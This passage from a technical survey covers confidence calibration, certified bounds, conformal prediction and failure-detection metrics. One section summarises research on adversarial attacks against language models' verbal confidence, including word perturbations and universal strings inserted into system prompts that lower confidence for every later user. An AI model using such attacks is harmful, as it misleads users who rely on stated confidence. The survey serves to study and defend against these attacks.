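Finlay and colleagues used training problems with numerical answers, which a program can check reliably, so their experiments don't show how large these effects would be in practice. In Khan and Misri's experiments, noisy training labels made a text classifier underconfident, and the formula also gives underconfidence for a grader that rejects right answers. Preference alignment is harder to analyse this way because people's preferences depend on more than whether a reply is right. If people prefer replies that sound sure, the training rewards confidence whether or not the reply is right.

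### Attacks on verbal confidence

An attacker can read a model's verbal confidence in its reply and use it to guide an attack, even without access to the model's token probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used it to search for small changes to a question that lower the stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, then checked the results on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. None of these is a reasoning model, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The questions came from MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer).

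Some of the attacks find the words that affect confidence most and misspell them or replace them with synonyms. Others make random typos, or randomly replace, swap and delete words. The table gives averages over the two main models, the three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence.

| Change to the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
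|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for selected words | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random replacements, swaps and deletions | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |

The change in answers is more worrying than the fall in confidence. If random word changes turn 42% of the right answers into wrong ones, confidence should fall by much more than eight points, unless many wrong answers also become right. When GPT-3.5 answered TruthfulQA questions directly, these changes lowered its confidence on only 9% of the questions but changed 22% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. It must often have switched answers without becoming less confident.

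These attacks can change the model's answer as well as its confidence, unlike the pure confidence attacks that Galil and El-Yaniv ran on image classifiers. Obadinma and Zhu don't count every changed answer as a failure of the confidence score, and some of the changes may be reasonable. Deleting a word can change a question's meaning, and their similarity threshold can't fully rule this out. This could be one reason the random word changes altered more answers than the synonyms did.

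Asking the model several times and averaging its stated scores did not protect them from changes in wording. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on TruthfulQA, random word changes lowered its confidence on 54% of questions with averaging and 22% without it. The drops were smaller with averaging, at 6.5 points instead of 9.9. A single score moves only from one round number to another, while an average can drop by a point or two. The repeated answers also vary randomly, so a search that keeps the lowest result will find some drops even if the new wording has no effect.

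Obadinma and Zhu also searched for strings of words that, when added to a system prompt, lower a model's confidence on many different questions. An attacker who inserted such a string would affect every later user, even if their questions were ordinary. Across all the attacks in the study, average confidence fell by up to 30%.

They conclude that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or counterproductive. A likely obstacle is that synonyms and typos are also common in honest questions, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacks would reject many of those too. Correcting spelling would not stop attacks that use synonyms.

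### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by editing a program, running it and reading the error messages. Because long runs are expensive, a developer may use a trained predictor to stop a run as soon as the outcome seems clear. The predictor's confidence has to be reliable for agents that were not in its training data.

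*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests a predictor that uses an agent's actions and their results so far to estimate the run's chance of success and chance of failure. The predictor stops the run when either estimate reaches 0.95. The test used 4,989 runs by ten agents with different underlying language models, all working on the same 500 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and applied it to the tenth.

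Across all agents, the average score at the stopping point was 2 percentage points too high for predicted successes and 11 points too high for predicted failures. Part of the error arose because some agents succeed more often than others. One can correct for this by multiplying the odds of success by the ratio of the new agent's odds to the training agents' odds. If the training agents solve 70% of the tasks (odds of 2.33) and the new agent solves 50% (odds of 1), the ratio is 0.43, and a success score of 0.95 becomes 0.89. The correction reduced the error for predicted failures to 4 points and left the error for predicted successes at about 2. Because it requires the new agent's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance, Cao uses it only to separate the causes of the error.

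The averages hid a large error for one agent. The predictor stopped 235 gpt-5-mini runs because it rated them near-certain to succeed. Their average score was 0.97, but only 78% succeeded.

To check whether such differences were widespread, Cao removed two agents at a time from the training data and compared the predictor's corrected errors on the two. The median difference over the eligible pairs was 0.018 for successes and 0.039 for failures, both below the limit of 0.05 set in advance, so the audit found no broad failure. But the median can't rule out a serious problem with a single agent, because each agent belongs to only nine of the 45 possible pairs and even a very large error for one would barely change the median.

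Two errors persisted across different groups of training agents, halves of the tasks and stopping thresholds. Even after the correction, the predictor was typically 14 percentage points too confident that gpt-5-mini would succeed, and 11 points too confident that claude-opus-4.6 would fail. Cao then looked for the same errors on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor never became confident enough there to stop a gpt-5-mini run as a success, so that error could not be measured, and the error for claude-opus-4.6 did not meet the criterion for persistence. A developer who adds a new agent would therefore have to check the predictor on that agent's runs and on the kind of task it will do.

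## Proofs and certified bounds

The experiments described so far test particular inputs, shifts and attacks, so a network that passes them may still fail on others. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Some proofs show that confidence scores must fail under certain conditions, and others bound how far an attacker can move the scores.

### High confidence far from the data

Many image networks alternate layers that multiply and add their inputs with a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes such a network almost certain of its answer. The argument has three steps:

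1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are linear functions of the input plus constants. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.
2. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A straight path that leaves a region can therefore never come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
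3. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate along the path. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax function pushes its score toward 1.

Take a network with a single number $x$ as its input and two classes, A and B, whose training examples all lie between 0 and 4. Suppose the logit of A minus the logit of B is

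$$d(x)=-1+2\max(0,x-1)-1.5\max(0,x-3).$$

The score for A is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Between 1 and 3, $d$ rises by 2 for every unit of $x$, and above 3 it rises by 0.5. The score for A is 0.953 at $x=3$, 0.9997 at $x=13$ and 0.999998 at $x=23$, although no training example is near 23. Below 1, both ReLUs output zero and $d$ stays at −1, so the score for B stays at 0.73. The theorem excludes such regions, where two logits change in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider them very unlikely in a normally trained network.

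Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because with a temperature of 10 the score still reaches 0.999998, at $x=257$ instead of $x=23$. The theorem also helps explain the overconfidence that Ulmer and colleagues found on faulty patient records.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs because their brightness has a maximum, which limits how far they can be from the data. To test whether the effect appears anyway, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and at least 98.7% of the images still had confidence scores above 95% on all four datasets. The proof covers convolutional and residual networks, but not transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by each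 other.

One older type of network has the opposite guarantee. A radial basis function network compares an input $x$ with each training example $x_l$, and its logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$, which shrink quickly with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

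$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\,\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The guarantee doesn't make the scores right closer to the data, and distance between pixel values is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing.

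For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data and penalised high scores on them. A stronger version, ACET, first searches near each noise image for the image with the highest score, then penalises that score. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
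| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET lowered confidence on noise and house numbers without harming accuracy, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training data. It also doesn't guarantee low confidence, since multiplying noise images by a median factor of 45 still made the ACET network 99.9% confident. In 2018, Hein and colleagues described a guarantee for neural networks like the one for radial basis functions as an important open problem.

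### Calibration on new data needs an assumption

Labels can change even when the inputs look the same as the training data, for example when a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died. Suppose a model gives a group of patients at one hospital a score of 0.9, and 90% of its answers for them are right. A second hospital has patients with exactly the same measurements, but the model may be right about them 90% of the time or only 50%. A recalibration method that uses labels from the first hospital and only measurements from the second must give the same score in both cases, however much unlabelled data it has. If that score is 0.7, it is off by 0.2 either way, and any other score is further off in one of the two cases.

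*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the same point about accuracy. Complete knowledge of the old distribution and of the new distribution of inputs isn't enough to work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a classification problem in which either of two features might determine the new labels, and no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to tell which one does.

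An assumption about the type of shift can solve the problem. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each label given the input stays the same, which determines the right scores if the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. Under label shift, the share of each class changes but the inputs within each class look the same. The same unlabelled data can fit both assumptions equally well, yet the two can give different scores. Suppose half the patients at one hospital are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. A patient with a positive test then has an 80% chance of being ill. At a second hospital, 32% of the tests are positive. Under covariate shift, a positive test there still means an 80% chance of illness. Under label shift, 20% of the patients there must be ill, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a positive test means a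 50% chance.

Calibrating on the old labels can leave the scores further from the truth than not calibrating at all. This happened in an artificial example from *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), where between 70% and 80% of the old cases in one region were positive, compared with nearly all of the new ones.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how such shifts affect a system with a certified confidence threshold. The system sorts user requests and should decline those outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the old policy's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data with the exact new shares restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the labels changed but the inputs didn't. Recalibrating with new labels restored precision after a 5% change of this kind but roughly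 halved coverage, and after a 10% change the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was too slow to prevent the errors, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Sets of answers instead of single scores

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For that rate, one can take 99 labelled calibration images and record the probability that the network assigned to the true class of each. The tenth-lowest probability becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new image contains every class with at least that probability. If the cutoff is 0.15, a photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox gets the set "cat or dog".

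The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It falls below the cutoff only if it is among the ten lowest, so the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, this holds for any model and any data distribution. But the rate is an average, so if one image in five is hard, the sets could contain the true class for 98% of the easy images and only 58% of the hard ones.

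Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If each calibration example $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and $\text{TV}_i$ is its total variation distance from the new example (the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions give to any event), the guarantee becomes

$$P(\text{the set contains the truth})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-2\sum_i w_i\,\text{TV}_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate. With an error rate of 10%, weights that add up to at most 1 and a distance of 0.1 for every example, the guaranteed rate drops from 90% to 70%. At a distance of 0.45, nothing is left of it. Giving less weight to examples that are probably out of date reduces the loss.

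*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes instead that the label shares stay the same, the inputs within each class move at most a fixed distance, and the conformal score changes at a limited rate as the input moves. For example, if these limits mean that no score can move by more than 0.02, and no interval of that width contains more than 6% of the scores, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label can change by at most 6 percentage points.

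Without an assumption of this kind, a guarantee on new, unlabelled data can require sets too large to be useful. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that any method with such a guarantee must, in the worst case, return sets that contain on average at least $(1-\alpha)K$ of the $K$ classes. The worst case is a new dataset whose labels are random, with every class equally likely for every input. A set of 50 out of 100 classes then contains the true label half the time, so a 90% guarantee requires 90 classes on average.

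Label noise in the calibration set often makes the sets too large. Suppose there are ten classes and 20% of the calibration labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. Even if the sets contain every true label, they must also contain half the wrong ones to cover 90% of the recorded labels, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. That takes at least 5.5 classes per set on average, although an accurate network might need little more than one. The sets then contain the true class nearly 100% of the time, which is safe, but they are too large to be helpful. Noise can also make the sets too small, for example if the wrong labels match the network's mistakes.

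Penso extends his noise correction for temperature scaling to conformal prediction, by estimating what the scores would have been with correct labels. With symmetric noise at a known rate $e$, averages are enough for this. If the sets have an average size of $m$ and contain a share $\tilde c$ of the recorded labels, the share of true labels they contain is

$$c=\frac{\tilde c-\dfrac{e\,m}{K-1}}{1-\dfrac{eK}{K-1}} .$$

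With ten classes, 20% label noise and an average set size of 1.3, prediction sets that contain 72.9% of the recorded labels contain 90% of the true ones. One therefore chooses the cutoff that covers 72.9% of the recorded labels instead of 90%. A guarantee also needs a safety margin for sampling error, and this margin depends on the size of the calibration set.

A similar adjustment protects the sets from a bounded attack. Suppose an attacker can lower the probability of any class by at most 0.08. If the true class had a probability of at least 0.15 before the attack, it has at least 0.07 afterwards, so lowering the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.07 preserves the 90% guarantee. The set for the photograph above then also includes "fox". Work on robust conformal prediction, such as a 2022 paper by Asaf Gendler and colleagues, uses certified models to find out how far an attack can move the scores.

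### How far an attack can move a score

A certificate is a proven bound on how far a model's output can move under any change within the perturbation budget. For large networks, a common way to get one is randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of an input with different random noise and combines the results. The original version for Gaussian noise (Cohen et al., 2019) takes a majority vote. This certifies the answer but not its confidence, because a copy that gives "cat" a score of 51% counts as much as one that gives it 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues found in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the network's confidence had little to do with how large a change a label could withstand.

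They average the confidence scores of the noisy copies instead. Moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the distance is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap, so the average can't change much. The worst possible network gives a score of 1 to every point on one side of a flat boundary and 0 to every point on the other side, with the boundary at right angles to the attack. If $p$ is the average score before the attack, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $R$ the largest distance the attacker can move the input, the average after the attack lies between

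$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac R\sigma\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac R\sigma\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Let $p=0.9$ and $R=\sigma=0.25$, so that $R/\sigma=1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$, the lower bound is $\Phi(1.28-1)\approx 0.61$ and the upper bound is $\Phi(1.28+1)\approx 0.99$. No attack within distance $R$ can push the score outside these bounds. Because the score stays above one half, the answer can't change either.

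The exact average is unknown, so one has to estimate it from a sample and allow for sampling error. Kumar and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. In the example, allowing for sampling error lowers the guaranteed score from 0.61 to 0.60. With 100 copies, the same calculation gives a guaranteed score of only 0.33.

They get a tighter bound by using the whole distribution of scores instead of just the average. Suppose three quarters of the noisy copies have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.6, so the average is again 0.9. No copy is below 0.6, so the attack can only affect the remaining 0.4 that some copies have on top. The lower bound becomes

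$$0.6+0.4\,\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(0.75)-1\bigr)=0.75 .$$

In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method certified noticeably more images at a given confidence threshold than the bound from the average alone.

The distances are small. The bound measures them as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.25 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 image change by about 1.2 of the usual 255 brightness steps, but only by about 0.16 steps in an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Such certificates don't cover ordinary shifts, since brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by ten steps moves it by about 2.2. The certificates also need a numerical distance between inputs, which is hard to define for text.

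The guarantee applies only to the smoothed score, so a system that relies on it has to run the network on many noisy copies of every input. The original network has no guarantee, even if the smoothed model has been certified. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes in the input, but it also hides details that the network needs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a certified score may still be badly calibrated, because the proof limits how much the score can change, not how inaccurate it was originally.

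### Certified calibration error

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) turned these bounds on single scores into bounds on the calibration of a whole test set. With changes limited to two brightness steps, one of the paper's own confidence attacks raised the calibration error of an ImageNet network from 3.7% to 47.2%. For an adversarially trained network, the most damaging attack raised it from 9.0% to 13.5%.

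Their method starts from a set of predictions whose answers no attack within the budget can change, and whose scores it can move only between a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$. The worst Brier score is then easy to find, because the attacker lowers the score of every right answer to $l_n$ and raises that of every wrong one to $u_n$. Counting only the top score of each prediction, this gives:

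$$\text{certified Brier score}=\frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{n\,\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{n\,\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Bigr).$$

If a classifier gives every answer a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its Brier score is 0.09. If an attacker can move every score between 0.61 and 0.99, as in the example above, the certified Brier score is 0.23.

The certified calibration error is the highest ECE that an attacker can cause within the budget. It is harder to compute than the worst-case Brier score because the errors of right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel out. Suppose an attacker can move a right answer's score between 0.60 and 0.75, and a wrong answer's score between 0.45 and 0.62. Setting them to 0.60 and 0.62 gives the worst Brier score. But with bins of width 0.1, both scores fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.61 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is only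 0.11. Lowering the wrong answer's score to 0.59 moves it into a separate bin and raises the ECE to 0.495.

The attacker therefore has to choose both a bin and a score for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables, and solve it approximately with a method called ADMM. On ImageNet, this found higher calibration errors than the two simpler methods they tried, in some cases by about 20 percentage points. But an approximate search may miss the worst case, so the result isn't a strict certificate. A strict upper limit is easy to compute if one ignores the cancelling within bins:

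$$\text{ECE}\ \le\ \frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{n\,\text{right}}(1-l_n)+\sum_{n\,\text{wrong}}u_n\Bigr).$$

For the two answers above, it is 0.51. If the attacker can move every score as far as the softmax function permits, the formula gives the maximum for attacks without a budget, $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy.

Emde and colleagues also use these worst cases in training. They take a smoothed network that has already had adversarial training and train it for ten more epochs on images altered to worsen either the Brier score or the ECE. The table shows the approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the change per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image, and the third gives the share of images for which the right answer is certified.

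| Distance | Brightness steps | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training only | Then trained against Brier attacks | Then trained against ECE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The extra training made a clear difference only at the two larger distances, where the calibration error remained above 40%. On ImageNet, the gains were one to two percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because it started from only one to three baseline networks and the table shows the best of many training settings for the new methods. However, more training with ordinary label attacks didn't produce equally good calibration.

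The calibration figures also leave out every image whose answer an attack might change. At a distance of 1.00, this probably excludes a large share of the test set, including the images closest to the decision boundary. The calculation needs the true labels, so it bounds the calibration error under attack only for this test set, not for future inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs under attack

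The upper bound on a smoothed score can also certify that a system will keep rejecting an unfamiliar input. Suppose the highest smoothed probability for an image of an unknown animal is 0.3. With $R=\sigma$, an attacker can raise it to at most $\Phi(-0.52+1)=0.68$, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 will still reject the image. This guarantee requires the score to be low before the attack, which smoothing doesn't ensure.

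Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use smoothing without a certificate. Their detector, ROSS, computes an existing detection score for 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median $S_{\text{med}}$. It also measures how much the scores vary, using the median distance $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ from that median, because they expect the scores of unfamiliar images to be less stable. The final score is

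$$S=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Bigr),$$

where $S_{95}$ is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed and $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. If the median is 0.1 above the threshold, a $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ of 0.01 turns this excess into 0.6, while a less stable score with a $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ of 0.1 turns it into 0.15. The threshold prevents the method from rewarding images whose scores are stable but low.

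The table shows the average AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from six collections of unfamiliar ones, using the largest softmax probability as the underlying score.

| Budget, in brightness steps | Attack that raises scores: softmax | Same attack: ROSS | Attack that lowers scores: softmax | Same attack: ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.8% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 70.0% | 48.7% | 69.7% |
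| 8 | 3.8% | 52.7% | 27.9% | 52.3% |

ROSS withstood both kinds of attack about equally well, but with a budget of eight steps it did little better than guessing. Much of the benefit seems to come from the median, which alone had an AUROC of 84.18% on unattacked ImageNet images, compared with 84.21% for the full method. With a different underlying score on CIFAR-10, increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 raised the AUROC under the strongest score-raising attack from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered it on unattacked images from 91.2% to 84.7%. On a modern graphics card, the 25 copies added about 20% to the running time, because the card processes them in parallel.

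Most of these attacks target the underlying score instead of the final one. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the final score, but that attack was weaker, which they attribute to the randomness of the noise. An attack with more accurate information about its target should normally do at least as well, so a better attack on the final score might still succeed.

The median score over noisy copies of an image can also be certified. If an attacker can move the image by one standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy scores. But ROSS uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by two brightness steps moves the image by 0.43, more than four standard deviations. The bounds would then be roughly the 0.001st and 99.999th percentiles, which are almost the lowest and highest possible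 scores and can't be estimated from 25 copies.

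## How studies evaluate confidence scores

Some of the studies described so far report ECE and others report AUROC or AURC, and they test different disturbances, so their results are hard to compare. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) examined this problem for image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They found that researchers in four fields all try to catch a classifier's mistakes but test confidence scores in incompatible ways.

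### Four fields with one aim

The four fields differ in what they measure:

- **Misclassification detection** measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, usually by AUROC.
- **Out-of-distribution detection** measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from novel-class inputs, also by AUROC.
- **Selective classification** measures the error rate that remains after the system rejects its least confident answers, mostly on familiar data.
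- **Predictive uncertainty quantification** uses proper scoring rules such as log loss. These need class probabilities, so they can't evaluate a score based on distance, for example.

Because of these divisions, according to Jaeger and colleagues, no earlier study had compared three very similar methods. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an option to abstain, and DeVries and Taylor's network learns when to accept a training penalty in exchange for hints about the correct label.

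AUROC can also be misleading when a method changes the classifier. Suppose a network makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method causes 10 more errors, but they all get the lowest confidence scores. The AUROC rises to about 0.90, although the network is now wrong twice as often.

Success in OOD detection is hard to define. If a classifier is trained to distinguish apes from bears, an image of an ape of an unfamiliar breed is arguably an outlier, but the classifier may still label it correctly. The usual test also rewards high confidence on familiar images, even when the classifier gets them wrong.

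Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements. A test should use one measure that works for any confidence score and accounts for the classifier's accuracy, cover many kinds of shift, and treat the classifier's own mistakes as the cases to detect. They chose AURC as the measure. When they tested inputs from new classes, where every answer is wrong, they excluded misclassified images from familiar classes to keep the focus on the new ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) instead assesses both kinds of failure together, with a separate score and threshold for each.

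### How softmax confidence fared

The resulting benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The shifts include unfamiliar subclasses, 15 types of corruption at five intensities, and new classes. The table shows the AURC of several scores for convolutional networks (lower is better). In the fourth column, the networks learned groups of CIFAR-100 classes and were tested on images of classes that belong to those groups but were missing from the training data.

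| Score | Wildlife, familiar | Wildlife, shifted | CIFAR-100, familiar | CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet as new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.321 |
| Softmax averaged over 50 dropout passes | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| Largest logit | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.270 |
| ConfidNet | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.285 |
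| DeepGamblers | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.376 | 0.291 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.338 |

No specialised method beat the softmax scores across the whole range of shifts. Methods from OOD detection did best when the new classes came from a very different dataset, but they were usually worse than softmax when the right answer was still one of the network's classes.

Jaeger and colleagues count the dropout average as a softmax baseline, and it was better than a single softmax score in every column of this table. But when a vision transformer classified slides under a shift, dropout was much worse, with an AURC of 0.304 compared with 0.063 without it. The benchmark didn't include deep ensembles, which did well under shift in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. The benchmark therefore shows that several specialised scores failed to generalise, but it doesn't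 establish that the plain softmax score is the best choice.

Which confidence score does better can depend on the measure. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout average on familiar CIFAR-100 images, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also raised the network's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, which gave dropout the lower AURC. A user who wants few undetected errors would be better off with dropout.

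AURC is harder to interpret for new classes, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AURC of 0.226 with CIFAR-100 as the new classes and 0.429 with house numbers. The AURC was higher for house numbers because the test set contained 26,032 of them and only 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, not because they were harder to detect. Even a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of 0.184 for CIFAR-100 and 0.409 for house numbers. The softmax score's AURC was 0.042 above that minimum for CIFAR-100 and only 0.020 above it for house numbers.

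Rounding also put softmax scores at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. Computers usually store the scores as 32-bit numbers and round the highest ones to exactly 1, so answers with different logits can get the same score. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a vision transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

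### A correction to the risk-coverage measure

Two years later, Jaeger and Lüth were among the researchers who replaced the recommended measure, AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to high-confidence errors.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, two of them wrong. In ranking A, the errors are the most and the least confident answers, while in ranking B they are fifth and sixth. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5, but the AURC is 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B. The error at the top of ranking A raises the error rate at every step of the curve, and it does so most at the early steps, when few answers have been accepted. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle.

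Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). At each step, it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of the number of accepted ones. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle, and rankings A and B both get 0.10. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the new measure is

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

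AUGRC is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence score. Raising accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves (lowers) AUGRC, but can worsen AURC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC on the in-distribution test images of the FD-Shifts benchmark, the top three changed on five of the six datasets.

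The correction matters for label noise because the most confident "errors" in a test set are often mistakes in the labels. On CIFAR-10, one method scored better on AURC than another that had higher accuracy and higher AUROC, because of a few highly confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. FD-Shifts uses 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a single wrong label on the most confident answer adds about 0.0011 to AURC, which is more than the vision transformer's total AURC of 0.00095 on that test.

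Even so, it can be reasonable to give extra weight to confident errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the excess AURC as its main summary because two scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many errors they place near the top of the ranking. A system that acts only on its most confident answers would do better with ranking B than with ranking A, and AUGRC doesn't show this difference. This argument holds only if the labels are trustworthy.

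Programming choices can affect the result too. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published AURC program put tied scores in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Another program let the risk drop to zero after the last threshold, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same top score. AUGRC also allows error measures other than accuracy, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes is often unsuitable when some classes are rare.

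### Common measures as tests of robustness

There are even more measures to choose from for calibration. Lane identified 82 major metrics and sorted them into five families: those that compare individual predictions with their outcomes, use bins, fit a curve, track cumulative differences, or apply to object detection. Researchers have proposed about ten new metrics a year since the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. To study robustness, researchers must also decide which disturbed data to apply a metric to and how to combine the results.

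ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 100 predictions have a score of 0.62 and are 72% accurate, while another 100 have a score of 0.68 and are 58% accurate. With bins of width 0.1, all 200 fall into the same bin, whose average score and accuracy are both 0.65, so the errors cancel and ECE is zero. Bins of width 0.05 separate the two sets, and ECE is 0.10. Lane describes a grouping diagram that can reveal this cancelling by splitting each bin into two groups of inputs with very different accuracies. The diagram requires the inputs' features.

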